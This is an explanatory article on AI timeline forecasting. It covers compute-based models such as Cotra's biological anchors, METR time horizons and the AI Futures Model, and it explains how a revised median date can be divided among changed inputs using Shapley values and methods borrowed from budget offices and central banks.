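# Why AI timeline medians changed: tracing published revisions to their inputs

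## How a compute-based forecast produces a median date

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of ability or influence, called the milestone. The milestone might be the full automation of computer programming, or an effect on the world as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody can name the date with confidence, so forecasters spread their probability over many years and usually publish the median date, by which they give the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. Many prominent forecasts since 2020 derive this date from computation, or "compute". The forecaster estimates how much compute it would take to train an AI system that reaches the milestone, projects how fast developers' compute will grow, and finds the year in which they will have enough.

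Forecasters sometimes revise these medians by a decade or more, and what a reader should conclude depends on the reason. If a median moves five years earlier because AI companies spent more than the forecaster expected, a reader who had accepted the old spending figure should also move their date earlier. If it moves because the forecaster fixed a mistake in a formula, the reader has learned only that the old date deserved less trust than it got. If it moves because the forecaster switched to an easier milestone, the two dates are no longer comparable, and the reader has no reason to expect faster progress. Real revisions mix these causes. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, and the group attributed more of its change of view to better modelling than to new evidence.

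### The basic calculation

Forecasters count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. The counts are so large that they work in powers of ten, and call each factor of ten an order of magnitude. Let R be the training requirement, C the compute available to the largest training run today (adjusted for efficiency, as explained below), and g the orders of magnitude gained per year. Then:

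years to arrival = (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ C) ÷ g

If a milestone requires 10³⁵ FLOP and the largest training run so far used 10²³, the gap is 12 orders of magnitude, which takes 24 years to close at 0.5 orders a year. These round numbers are close to the 2020 figures. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on that year's main forecast from the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the training of GPT-3, then the most advanced language model, at about 10²³ FLOP and the remaining gap at about 12 orders of magnitude.

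Lowering the compute requirement tenfold brings the date forward by 1/g years, which is two years here, however wide the gap is. Changing the growth rate g rescales the whole wait, so the 24 years become 20 at 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and 12 at 1.0. A modest error in the growth rate can therefore move the date by more years than a large error in the requirement, especially when the milestone is far off.

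If growth varies, the forecaster adds up each year's gain until the total covers the gap. For example, if the gap is 12 orders of magnitude and compute grows by 0.7 orders a year for a decade and by 0.3 afterwards, the first ten years cover seven orders and the other five take almost 17 more years. The milestone then arrives after about 27 years, compared with 24 at a steady 0.5 orders a year.

### The four components of growth

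The supply side of the equation is effective compute: training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If the methods of 2024 reached a given performance with a tenth of the computation that the methods of 2020 needed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would count as 10²⁶ in 2020 terms. Four things raise it:

- spending, the money that developers put into chips and data centres for training;
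- computation per dollar, which rises as chips improve;
- training duration, the time for which a developer runs those chips on a single model;
- algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

Yearly multiples of the four multiply together, so their orders of magnitude add.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation updated in November 2026, covers the first three. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Those two figures multiply to 5.2, which seems to leave no growth for longer training runs to explain. This is probably because training costs already include duration, since a run that occupies the same chips for twice as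 long costs about twice as much. Hardware spending does not include duration, so someone who collects the components from different sources can easily count it twice. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI attributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training, and warned that an end to this trend could slow overall growth after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

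Algorithmic progress is the hardest of the four to measure. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less computation in 2019. That is a halving every 16 months, or about 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. Estimates for language models are higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a round-up from February 2026, lists three of between threefold and fourfold a year, or 0.5 to 0.6 orders of magnitude. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, by tracking the model that has reached each level of capability with the least computation so far and by including the training that comes after the main run.

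The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. With training compute growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, closing a gap of 12 orders takes about ten years if algorithms improve threefold annually and under five if they improve sixtyfold. But the sixtyfold rate describes how fast models trained with less compute match existing capabilities, and it may not apply to capabilities that no model has reached.

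A single number may also not be enough to describe algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates two quantities that are both called algorithmic progress. One is the fall in compute for equal capability, which the equation uses, and the other is the rise in capability for equal compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that measured efficiency gains depend strongly on the scale of training, so much of the apparent yearly improvement may be a by-product of larger runs. If that is right, the components are not independent, and a slowdown in spending would also slow measured algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Project pointed out in a 2026 update that effective compute also has to be defined relative to some measure of capability, because "equally capable" has to refer to a score on something.

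### The biological anchors report

The forecast that set the pattern came from Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Its milestone was transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. No one had trained such a system, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the requirement by analogy with brains, genomes and evolution. For the hypotheses that received most of the weight, the formula was:

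training FLOP = F × H × K·Pᵅ

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second (one second of experience at human speed). Cotra centred it on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times the report's central estimate for the human brain. P is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, around 3 × 10¹⁴. K·Pᵅ is the number of separate learning signals a model of that size needs, and in a worked example Cotra set K to 1,700 and α to 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much subjective time the model must process before it is clear whether a small change to it has helped or hurt.

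Multiplying these central values gives about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP if H is one second and about 2 × 10³⁸ if H is one year, close to the report's range of 10³¹ to 10³⁸. Changing the horizon length alone therefore changes the requirement by more than seven orders of magnitude, which is equivalent to 15 years at 0.5 orders a year. Cotra called horizon length the largest source of uncertainty and divided probability among six hypotheses, three of which differ only in H.

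| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | Computation in one human brain as it grows up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The formula, with H in seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome anchor | A parameter count based on the size of the human genome | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The formula, with H in hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The formula, with H in months or years | 15% |
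| Evolution anchor | Computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | 10% |

Cotra gave almost no probability to TAI requiring less than 10²³ FLOP, reasoning that a company would already have built it if so little compute were enough. For the last row, the report assumes that TAI will not arrive this century.

To estimate supply, Cotra projected trends in spending, the price of computation and algorithmic progress. Cotra treated algorithmic progress as lowering the requirement, while the equation above treats it as raising the supply, but both methods give the same date. For each future year, the projections give a probability that an affordable training run would meet the requirement. The median is the year in which that probability passes 50%, which was about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040.

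### Feedback from AI research, and time horizons

In Cotra's model, growth does not depend on how capable AI has become. Two successors, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, kept the biological method for estimating the requirement but added a feedback loop. As the AI Futures Project describes them, they divide AI research and development into many tasks, and AI takes over more of these as effective compute rises. The extra labour, together with compute for experiments, speeds up software improvements, with allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks, so g in the equation rises over time. If the first six of 12 orders of magnitude go by at 0.5 a year and the last six at 1.0, the wait is 18 years instead of 24. The size of the speedup is disputed, and some of the largest revisions depend on it.

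A newer family of models bases the requirement on AI test results instead of on the brain. These models usually use time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times human professionals on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, a model from 2025, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

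The simplest forecast extends the trend over calendar time. In early 2025 the best models had horizons of up to about an hour. METR took one working month, 167 hours, as its threshold for economically transformative AI, and reaching it from one hour takes 7.4 doublings. Those doublings take a little over four years at the seven-month doubling time METR measured from 2019 to 2025, and two and a half years at a four-month doubling time. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* derives a date of 2030 from the longer trend and 2027 from the more recent one.

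The AI Futures Model treats the time horizon as a function of effective compute. Its forecasters choose the horizon they think an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, would need. They then find R, the effective compute at which the trend reaches that horizon. The model projects when effective compute will reach R, taking into account a feedback loop in its growth.

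The forecast date then depends heavily on the shape of the trend. Many forecasters expect successive doublings of task length to get easier, because an AI that can manage a year-long project may need few new skills for a ten-year one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, found that replacing this assumption with a plain exponential delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, with every other input unchanged. METR (2026) warns that the model is highly sensitive to this choice and that there is little data to settle it. METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, well short of the task lengths that matter for the forecast.

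"Horizon" thus has two meanings in this literature. Cotra's effective horizon length describes a training problem, and a longer one means more compute and a later date. METR's time horizon describes how a finished system performs, so the milestone is nearer when this horizon is longer. The ideas are related, and METR names Cotra's report as earlier work on the subject, but evidence about one does not transfer directly to the other. A system might learn from signals that arrive every second and still complete tasks lasting hours, and Cotra listed this kind of generalisation among the reasons why the effective horizon length might turn out short. Astral Codex Ten's conclusion that METR's results rule out the report's horizon of seconds, because AI systems already do most tasks that take people seconds, therefore depends on a further assumption.

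### Medians, modes and adjusted forecasts

Because every input is uncertain, forecasters usually run the equation many times. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a new value for each input from a probability distribution for each run and calculates the arrival date. The median is the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone.

The mode is the most likely year. It usually falls before the median, because some runs of the forecast may put AI's arrival many decades away, which makes the median later. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, was named after a mode. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with newer median-based figures and reported the whole difference as a change of mind. The AI Futures Project corrected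 this error in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

A median-parameter run sets every input to its median and calculates one date. This is convenient for comparing models, but the result can differ from the simulation's median. Suppose AI must clear two independent obstacles, each equally likely to take 5, 10 or 15 years, and work on both starts now. The median-parameter run gives 10 years. But at least one obstacle takes 15 years in five of the nine equally likely combinations, so the simulation's median is 15 years.

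An all-things-considered forecast is the model's output adjusted by the forecaster's judgement, so its median can change even when the model doesn't. In December 2025 the model gave Eli Lifland, another of the project's forecasters, a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and for shortages of training data, and put the 10th percentile in 2027 and the 90th in 2085.

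## Ways of dividing a change in a median among its causes

Forecasters usually change several inputs between one published median and the next. Suppose a forecaster lowers the training requirement, raises the assumed growth of effective compute, and gets a median 16 years earlier. A reader who believes the new growth rate but doubts the lower requirement will want to know how much of the change came from growth. To find out, someone has to rerun the model with some inputs at their old values and others at their new ones. The methods for dividing up the 16 years differ in which of these mixed runs they use and how they combine them.

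In the example below, the gap between available and required compute falls from 12 orders of magnitude to 8, and growth rises from 0.5 orders a year to 1. Dividing the gap by the growth rate gives four possible waits:

| | Growth of 0.5 orders a year | Growth of 1 order a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 12 orders | 24 years (old forecast) | 12 years |
| Gap of 8 orders | 16 years | 8 years (new forecast) |

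All four waits start in the same year. If the forecaster had made the new forecast two years after the old one, the gap would have shrunk by one order of magnitude from expected growth alone. An analyst would have to subtract that expected progress before attributing any of the change to a revision.

### Four methods and their answers

One-at-a-time substitution changes a single input in the old model to its new value and recalculates the date. Raising growth alone shortens the wait by 12 years, from 24 to 12. Lowering the requirement alone shortens it by eight years, from 24 to 16. These reductions add up to 20 years, although the forecast moved by only 16.

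The extra four years come from double counting. The lower requirement removes four orders of magnitude that would have taken eight years to cross at the old growth rate, and the method attributes all eight years to the lower requirement. It also attributes four years to faster growth, for crossing those same four orders in four years instead of eight, even though the new forecast no longer includes them.

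Removal starts from the new model and returns one input at a time to its old value. With the old growth rate, the wait is 16 years instead of eight, so growth accounts for eight years. With the old requirement, the wait is 12 years, so the requirement accounts for four. This time the two add up to 12 years, four less than the full change.

Moehle, Boyd and Ang saw the same pattern when they divided investment results among the parts of a trading strategy (*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, 2021). Substitution gave the parts too much credit and removal too little. The pattern reverses when changes only work together. Suppose AI must clear two obstacles in parallel, and a forecaster cuts the estimate for each from 20 years to ten. Cutting only one estimate would leave the forecast at 20 years, because the other obstacle would still take that long. Substitution therefore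 credits neither change with any of the ten-year reduction, while removal credits each with all of it.

Sequential replacement changes the inputs one after another, keeping each change in place, until the old model has become the new one. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes it as a common practice for explaining changes in banks' loss forecasts. The contributions always add up to the total, because each step starts where the last one ended, but their sizes depend on the order. Growth accounts for 12 years of the revision and the requirement for four if growth changes first, but each accounts for eight if the requirement changes first. Growth's share is therefore three quarters or half, depending on an order that may have been chosen arbitrarily.

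The Shapley average removes this dependence by averaging over every order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share the earnings of a coalition among its members. For two inputs a and b, with T as the wait, the formula is:

share of a = ½ × {[T(old a, old b) − T(new a, old b)] + [T(old a, new b) − T(new a, new b)]}

For growth this is ½ × (12 + 8), or ten years. For the requirement it is ½ × (8 + 4), or six.

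| Method | Years from growth | Years from the requirement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time substitution | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Removal | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Sequential, growth first | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Sequential, requirement first | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Shapley average | 10 | 6 | 16 |

The average divides credit for the change among its causes, but it can mislead a reader who wants a date. A reader who accepts the new growth rate but keeps the old requirement should expect a wait of 12 years, as the hybrid run gives. Subtracting growth's ten-year share from 24 gives 14 years, which no run of the model produces. Publishing the hybrid runs is therefore more helpful than publishing only the shares, since anyone can calculate the shares from the runs.

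### The Shapley average for many inputs

With n inputs, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ T(S) − T(S ∪ {i}) ]

S is a set of inputs that does not include i, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. T(S) is the wait when the inputs in S have their new values and all the others keep their old ones. The sum covers every such set, including the empty one. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S change before i. With three inputs, the weights are one third when i changes first, one sixth for each of the two cases in which one other input has already changed, and one third when i changes last.

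The method needs 2ⁿ runs for n inputs, and the forecaster already has two of them, the old forecast and the new one. A two-input revision needs only two more, so the four published runs of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model are enough to divide a revision of that size. A ten-input revision needs 1,022 more. When there are many inputs, Mei and Lin suggest sampling some of the orders at random and averaging over them. The shares still add up to the total, but each has a sampling error, which can be reduced by pairing each sampled order with its reverse.

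The shares also depend on what counts as one input. Suppose the rise in growth from 0.5 to 1 consists of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from faster spending and 0.2 from faster algorithmic progress. Treating these as separate inputs gives spending 6.0 years, algorithmic progress 4.2 and the requirement 5.8. The requirement's share falls from 6 to 5.8 only because the analyst split growth in two. The Owen value, a variant, prevents this by averaging only over orderings that keep the members of a group together. With spending and algorithmic progress grouped, the requirement stays at 6 years, and growth's ten years divide into 5.9 for spending and 4.1 for algorithmic progress. Mei and Lin advise analysts to choose the groups before they see the results.

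Moehle and colleagues prefer the Shapley average because it is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up, the baseline is correct, two inputs with identical effects get identical shares, and an input never loses credit when its effects grow. These conditions are reasonable for sharing credit, but they do not show what caused what. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) quotes Shapley's own description of the value as an assessment in advance, based on "ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". An analyst who knows something about how the inputs relate may have good reason to prefer a particular order. For example, some investment analysts credit the choice of sectors before the choice of stocks, because fund managers often decide in that order.

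### When the split is exact

The choice of method doesn't matter when effects add, as they do for changes to the compute requirement and to available compute if the growth rate is fixed. If compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, lowering the requirement by three orders of magnitude moves the forecast date six years earlier, and discovering that today's largest training run is one order of magnitude bigger than assumed moves it two years earlier. Every method gives these same two numbers, whichever change is applied first.

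*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two inputs have a joint effect on top of their separate ones, the Shapley average assigns half of it to each. In the example, the joint effect is the four-year double count, so the Shapley average takes two years off each one-at-a-time figure, turning 12 and 8 into 10 and 6. How much the choice of method matters depends on the size of the joint effect. Here it is a quarter of the total, but in one of the investment examples that Moehle and colleagues work through, it was 0.1 percentage points out of a difference of 1.9, and all the methods gave nearly the same answer.

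Yearly multiples for spending, hardware and algorithms multiply together, so their logarithms add. If growth rises from 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude a year and spending contributes 0.3 orders of the increase, spending accounts for exactly 60% of it. The years saved cannot be split the same way, because they are not proportional to the rise in growth. With a gap of 12 orders, the extra 0.3 alone saves nine years and the other 0.2 alone saves almost seven, but the two together save only 12.

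Another way to divide the change is to put the wait on a logarithmic scale. The new wait is a third of the old one, because doubling growth halves it and shrinking the gap from 12 to 8 divides it by a further 1.5. Taking logarithms attributes 63% of the change to growth and 37% to the requirement, or 10.1 and 5.9 of the 16 years. Integrated Gradients, another rule that Mei and Lin describe, moves all the inputs from old to new together in tiny steps and adds up each input's effect across the steps. It attributes 10.5 years to growth and 5.5 to the requirement. The rules that avoid choosing an order agree to within half a year, whereas the choice of order shifts the answer by four years. Integrated Gradients works only for inputs that can change gradually, so it cannot handle replacing one equation with another.

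### What goes wrong with medians

So far each run has produced one date. The median of a Monte Carlo simulation is harder to divide.

If only one input is uncertain, and the date always moves in the same direction as that input rises, the median input gives the median date. With several uncertain inputs, a revision can move the median of the simulations and the median-parameter run by different amounts. In the earlier example of two obstacles that might each take 5, 10 or 15 years, the median of the simulations was 15 years and the median-parameter run gave 10. If the forecaster becomes more confident and narrows both ranges to 9, 10 or 11 years, the median of the simulations falls to 11, but the median-parameter run still gives 10. An attribution based on median-parameter runs would miss this four-year change completely. The AI Futures Project used such runs for its five-year breakdown of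 December 2025, "for ease of reasoning".

A median can also change because the forecaster revises the correlation between inputs, which is easy to overlook. If the forecaster comes to believe that the two obstacles always turn out equally hard, the median wait falls from 15 years to ten, even though the forecaster's view of each obstacle has not changed. The individual inputs alone would not explain this revision, so an analyst has to count the correlation as an input too.

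Hybrid runs are also less meaningful when inputs are related. Kokotajlo tested a plain exponential trend in the AI Futures Model with every other input unchanged, then doubted that the others should stay fixed. Switching the trend changed how he interpreted time horizons, and so probably also the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. Mei and Lin recommend treating interdependent inputs as a single input, which loses some detail but avoids running combinations that nobody believes.

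A small change in probabilities can also make a median jump. For example, a forecaster might consider two scenarios, one in which the milestone arrives between the start of 2028 and the start of 2032, and one in which it arrives between 2050 and 2070, with the probability spread evenly over each period. If the early scenario has a 47% chance, the median is 2051. Two pieces of evidence then each add two percentage points to that scenario, which raises it to 51% and moves the median to late 2031. Whichever piece the analyst adds first moves the median by less than a year, and the other moves it by more than 18 years. The Shapley average assigns about 9.6 years to each, which is fair but hides how little either piece would have moved the median alone.

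A change in the probability of arrival by a fixed date is easier to divide among its causes than a change in the median. In this example, each piece of evidence raises the chance of arrival by 2040 by two percentage points, whichever comes first. Forecasters who weight several scenarios, as Cotra did with her six hypotheses, could therefore report how each change in the weights affected this probability as well as the median. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) uses the Shapley average to divide the change in a whole probability distribution.

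The more likely a forecast makes it that the milestone never arrives, the later its median, and each equal increase in that probability moves the median by more than the last. Suppose the milestone, if it arrives, is equally likely to do so at any time between 2030 and 2070. The median is 2050 with no chance of "never", 2055 with a 20% chance and 2063 with a 40% chance. Above 50%, there is no median date. A change in the average date would be easier to divide among causes, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but a forecast with any chance of "never" has no finite average date.

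### Reducing simulation noise

Two simulations of the same model give slightly different medians if they use different random draws. Suppose each simulation has 1,000 runs and, near the median, about 4% of the runs reach the milestone each year. The estimated median then has a standard error of about 0.4 years. The difference between the medians of two independent simulations has a standard error of almost 0.6 years, which is enough to hide the effect of a small revision.

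Common random numbers reduce this noise by using the same draws in both simulations. For each input in each run, the computer draws a number between 0 and 1 and treats it as a percentile. If the draw for growth is 0.83, the old model uses the 83rd percentile of the old growth distribution and the new model uses the 83rd percentile of the new one. An unusually fast world is then fast in both simulations, and much of the luck cancels out:

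variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

If the shared draws give the two estimated medians a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of their difference falls to about an eighth of a year. Starting both simulations from the same random seed may not keep the draws matched to the same inputs. If the new model has an additional input, it uses an extra random number in each run, so every later draw goes to a different input than before. Giving each input its own sequence of random numbers solves this. Common random numbers reduce only the chance variation between simulations, not the dependence on order or the jumps in the median.

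### How budget offices and central banks do it

Public institutions have had to explain their revised forecasts for much longer than AI forecasters have. The US Congressional Budget Office, which projects the federal budget for Congress, sorts its revisions into three categories. Legislative changes come from new laws, economic changes come from a new economic forecast, and technical changes cover everything else.

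In *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, CBO (2026) raised its projection of total deficits for 2026 to 2035 by $1.4 trillion. *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (2026), from the budget research group CRFB, lists the increase by category. Legislative changes added $3.4 trillion and economic changes added $0.7 trillion, while technical changes subtracted $2.7 trillion. CBO also divided the increase by policy. The 2025 reconciliation act, a large tax and spending law, added $4.7 trillion, and administrative action on immigration added $0.5 trillion. Higher tariffs subtracted $3.0 trillion, so everything else subtracted about $0.8 trillion. Each policy's figure includes its effects on the economy, which the three-way split would count as economic changes.

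Both divisions add up to the same total, but the categories show whether CBO's view of the economy changed, while the division by policy shows what a law cost. The components are several times larger than the net change, so expressing them as percentages of it would make little sense. The reconciliation act would account for more than 300% of the revision. Audoly and colleagues warn that shares of a total can mislead when some contributions are negative, and the same would apply to an AI forecast in which faster growth and a higher requirement nearly cancelled out.

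A residual category can obscure large changes in the world, as CBO's technical category shows. Most of the extra revenue in it comes from tariffs, which the president raised without a new law, though the category's name suggests corrections to CBO's methods. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections* also lists the executive's new immigration policies among the technical adjustments. Similarly, an AI forecaster who attributes a revision to "model improvements" could obscure the new evidence that prompted some of them.

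CBO also faces the problem of order. In a working paper on how it estimated the act's economic effects, CBO (2026) explains that it measured the act against the January 2025 projections, adjusted for court rulings and administrative actions up to April 10 of that year. This is close to one-at-a-time substitution from the old model. CBO acknowledges that later changes to tariffs and immigration policy interact with the act, so the act's actual effects will differ from the estimate.

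Central banks have a finer method for nowcasts, which are estimates of economic growth in the current quarter before the official figure is available. The New York Fed has published one since 2016, with a break from 2021 to 2023, and Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, describe how the original model updated its estimate every week. Before each statistical release, the model forecasts the number. The effect on the nowcast is then:

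impact = (actual figure − forecast figure) × weight

In the New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2018) for December 21, the model had expected real consumer spending to rise by 0.158%, and it rose by 0.326%. Multiplied by its weight of 0.215, this surprise of 0.168 percentage points raised the nowcast by 0.036 percentage points. A figure that matches the forecast has no effect, whatever its weight. By the same rule, if training compute grows as fast in a year as a forecaster assumed, that growth gives no reason to change the median.

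The nowcast reports have separate rows for changes that do not come from new releases. In the New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) for April 5, corrections to published data added 0.064 points and re-estimated parameters added 0.004. If AI forecasters kept similar tables, a corrected estimate of the compute behind an older model would go in the row for data corrections, and a new fit to the same benchmark scores would go in the row for parameters. Hayashi and Tachi (2021), in *The nowcast revision analysis extended*, showed how to trace both kinds of change to individual variables, which analysts could previously do only for new observations.

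Re-estimated parameters can still reflect new events. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, reconstructed how the current nowcast model would have performed in 2020. The first sign of recession came on April 1, when new parameter estimates were added to the model, including a special Covid factor that was active only from March to September of that year. A table that separated data from parameters would have listed this change under parameters, even though the pandemic was the reason for the new factor.

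### Past changes and ordinary sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a forecast would change if an input changed, or how much of the forecast's uncertainty comes from each input. CBO also does this in *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, which tests four unfavourable economic scenarios that would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits from 2027 to 2036. Because these figures concern what might happen, they don't explain why CBO's latest projection differs from the one before.

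Dividing a forecast's uncertainty among its inputs is easy to confuse with dividing a revision among them, because both can use the Shapley average. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) uses it to divide the variance of a model's output among related inputs. An input can have a large share of that variance but no share of a revision. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) proves that an input that keeps its value has a Shapley share of zero, because replacing it changes nothing at any point in any order. The effective horizon length was the largest source of uncertainty in Cotra's 2020 report, but it would explain none of a later revision that left it unchanged. Conversely, an input with a weak effect can account for most of a revision if the forecaster changes it enough.

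CBO's budget update of March 2020 is an extreme case. The economy accounted for none of the revision, even though it strongly affects tax revenue and spending and a recession was just beginning. CBO (2020) had kept its January economic forecast and updated the projections only for new laws and technical changes.

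## Changed values, changed models and changed milestones

An analyst can divide a revision among its causes only if the old and new dates are forecasts of the same event. In AI forecasting they often aren't, because forecasters change the event as well as the model's numbers and equations, sometimes all in one post.

A value change alters only the numbers. An analyst can test for one by entering the forecaster's new numbers in the old model and checking whether it gives the new date. The numbers must be ones the forecaster believes, because an analyst who is free to choose them can get almost any date out of almost any model. In the earlier example, either doubling the growth rate or cutting the requirement by six orders of magnitude halves the 24-year wait. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) describe a revision that is close to a pure value change. Kokotajlo's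 median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the reasons they list are new measurements and new estimates for inputs that their December 2025 model already had.

A model change alters the equations. One can test for it by running both models with the same values for their shared inputs and comparing the dates. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 treats the compute that researchers need for experiments as an input to software progress, while its predecessor counted only labour. The older model therefore had no number that could be changed to represent a shortage of experiment compute.

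A milestone has changed if the old and new forecasts are about different events, so that one could happen without the other. For example, an AI company might replace all its programmers with AI in 2029 while the AI is still too slow to count as a Superhuman Coder, the more demanding milestone that the AI Futures Project used in April 2025. That would settle a forecast for the Automated Coder but not one for the Superhuman Coder.

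A published date can also change when the forecaster's numbers, equations, milestone and beliefs about AI stay the same. The forecaster might report a median instead of the most likely year, or start to assume that governments will not slow AI development.

### Hard cases

A lower bar for the milestone can look like a changed value, as when Cotra lowered the bar for transformative AI in 2022. A less capable system takes less compute to train, so the model's training requirement falls. The old model gives the new date once it uses this smaller requirement, so the revision passes the test for a value change. But the new date does not apply to the original milestone.

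A forecaster can separate the effect of a changed belief from that of a changed definition by estimating today's requirement under both definitions. Suppose the published requirement falls from 10³⁵ FLOP to 10³³, and the forecaster would now give 10³⁴ for the original definition. One order of magnitude comes from a changed belief about training and the other from the changed definition. At 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, each brings the forecast forward by two years, but only the two years from the changed belief matter to someone interested in the original milestone.

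A bug fix makes a model's code match the equations the forecaster intended. The AI Futures Project found a bug in its April 2025 model, in the formula for how much AI would speed up research on the way to the Superhuman Coder. The bug explained half of the difference between the old and new models' estimates of that speedup. The other half came from the forecasters' choice of a more optimistic formula in the old model. Both errors made the old date too early, so a reader could not distinguish their effects by comparing the two dates alone. It seems best to count bug fixes as model changes but list them separately, because they reflect neither new evidence nor a new argument.

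The same model also contained an assumption that its authors had not noticed. A simple equation for software progress shows the problem:

yearly growth in software efficiency = k × E × S^(−β)

E is research effort, S is the efficiency already reached, k is a constant, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The April 2025 model in effect set β to zero, so if AI permanently doubled research effort, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. With β at 0.5, growth would fall back to its original rate once efficiency had quadrupled.

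Adding β is a model change, since the old equations did not contain it. But setting β to zero in the new equation recovers the old one, so an analyst can rerun the new model with β at zero and measure the effect as if it were a value change. The revision reflects a change of mind if the forecaster had considered diminishing returns and thought them negligible, or a corrected omission if the forecaster had overlooked them.

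### The milestones in use

The table lists milestones roughly from less to more demanding. Most of the definitions come from the AI Futures Project, which has largely stopped using the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because people define it differently.

| Milestone | What AI must be able to do | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace an AI company's whole coding staff, using 5% of the company's compute | Least demanding |
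| Superhuman Coder (SC) | Match a coding staff in which everyone is as good as the best coder, works 30 times faster and has 30 copies | Above AC |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Automate coding, and also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher | Above AC; the definitions do not fix its order relative to SC |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Equal top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Above SAR |
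| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional | Above TED-AI |
| Full economic automation | Do all work, physical work included, better and more cheaply than people | Probably after TED-AI; no fixed order relative to ASI |
| Transformative AI (TAI) | Change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | No fixed place |

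TAI has no fixed place in the order of milestones because it is defined by its effects on the world. A company could build a TED-AI and keep it in the laboratory, so TED-AI could come before TAI. But a less capable system could transform the economy first if enough businesses used it.

Two forecasts can use the same name for different events. In the AI Futures Project's earlier work, a Superhuman AI Researcher had to match a company's best researchers if there were 30 times as many of them, each working 30 times as fast. The December 2025 definition dropped both multipliers. Surveys also define the abbreviation HLMI differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses it for "human-level machine intelligence" and requires machines to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In other surveys it stands for "high-level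 machine intelligence" and covers every task.

Informal statements are harder still to compare. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people mean by "AI timelines", including the arrival of a capability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and human extinction. Even a careful record, the AI Futures Project's list of Kokotajlo's past AGI medians, includes both a 2020 remark about a "point of no return" and a 2023 estimate for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs.

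### Converting one milestone into another

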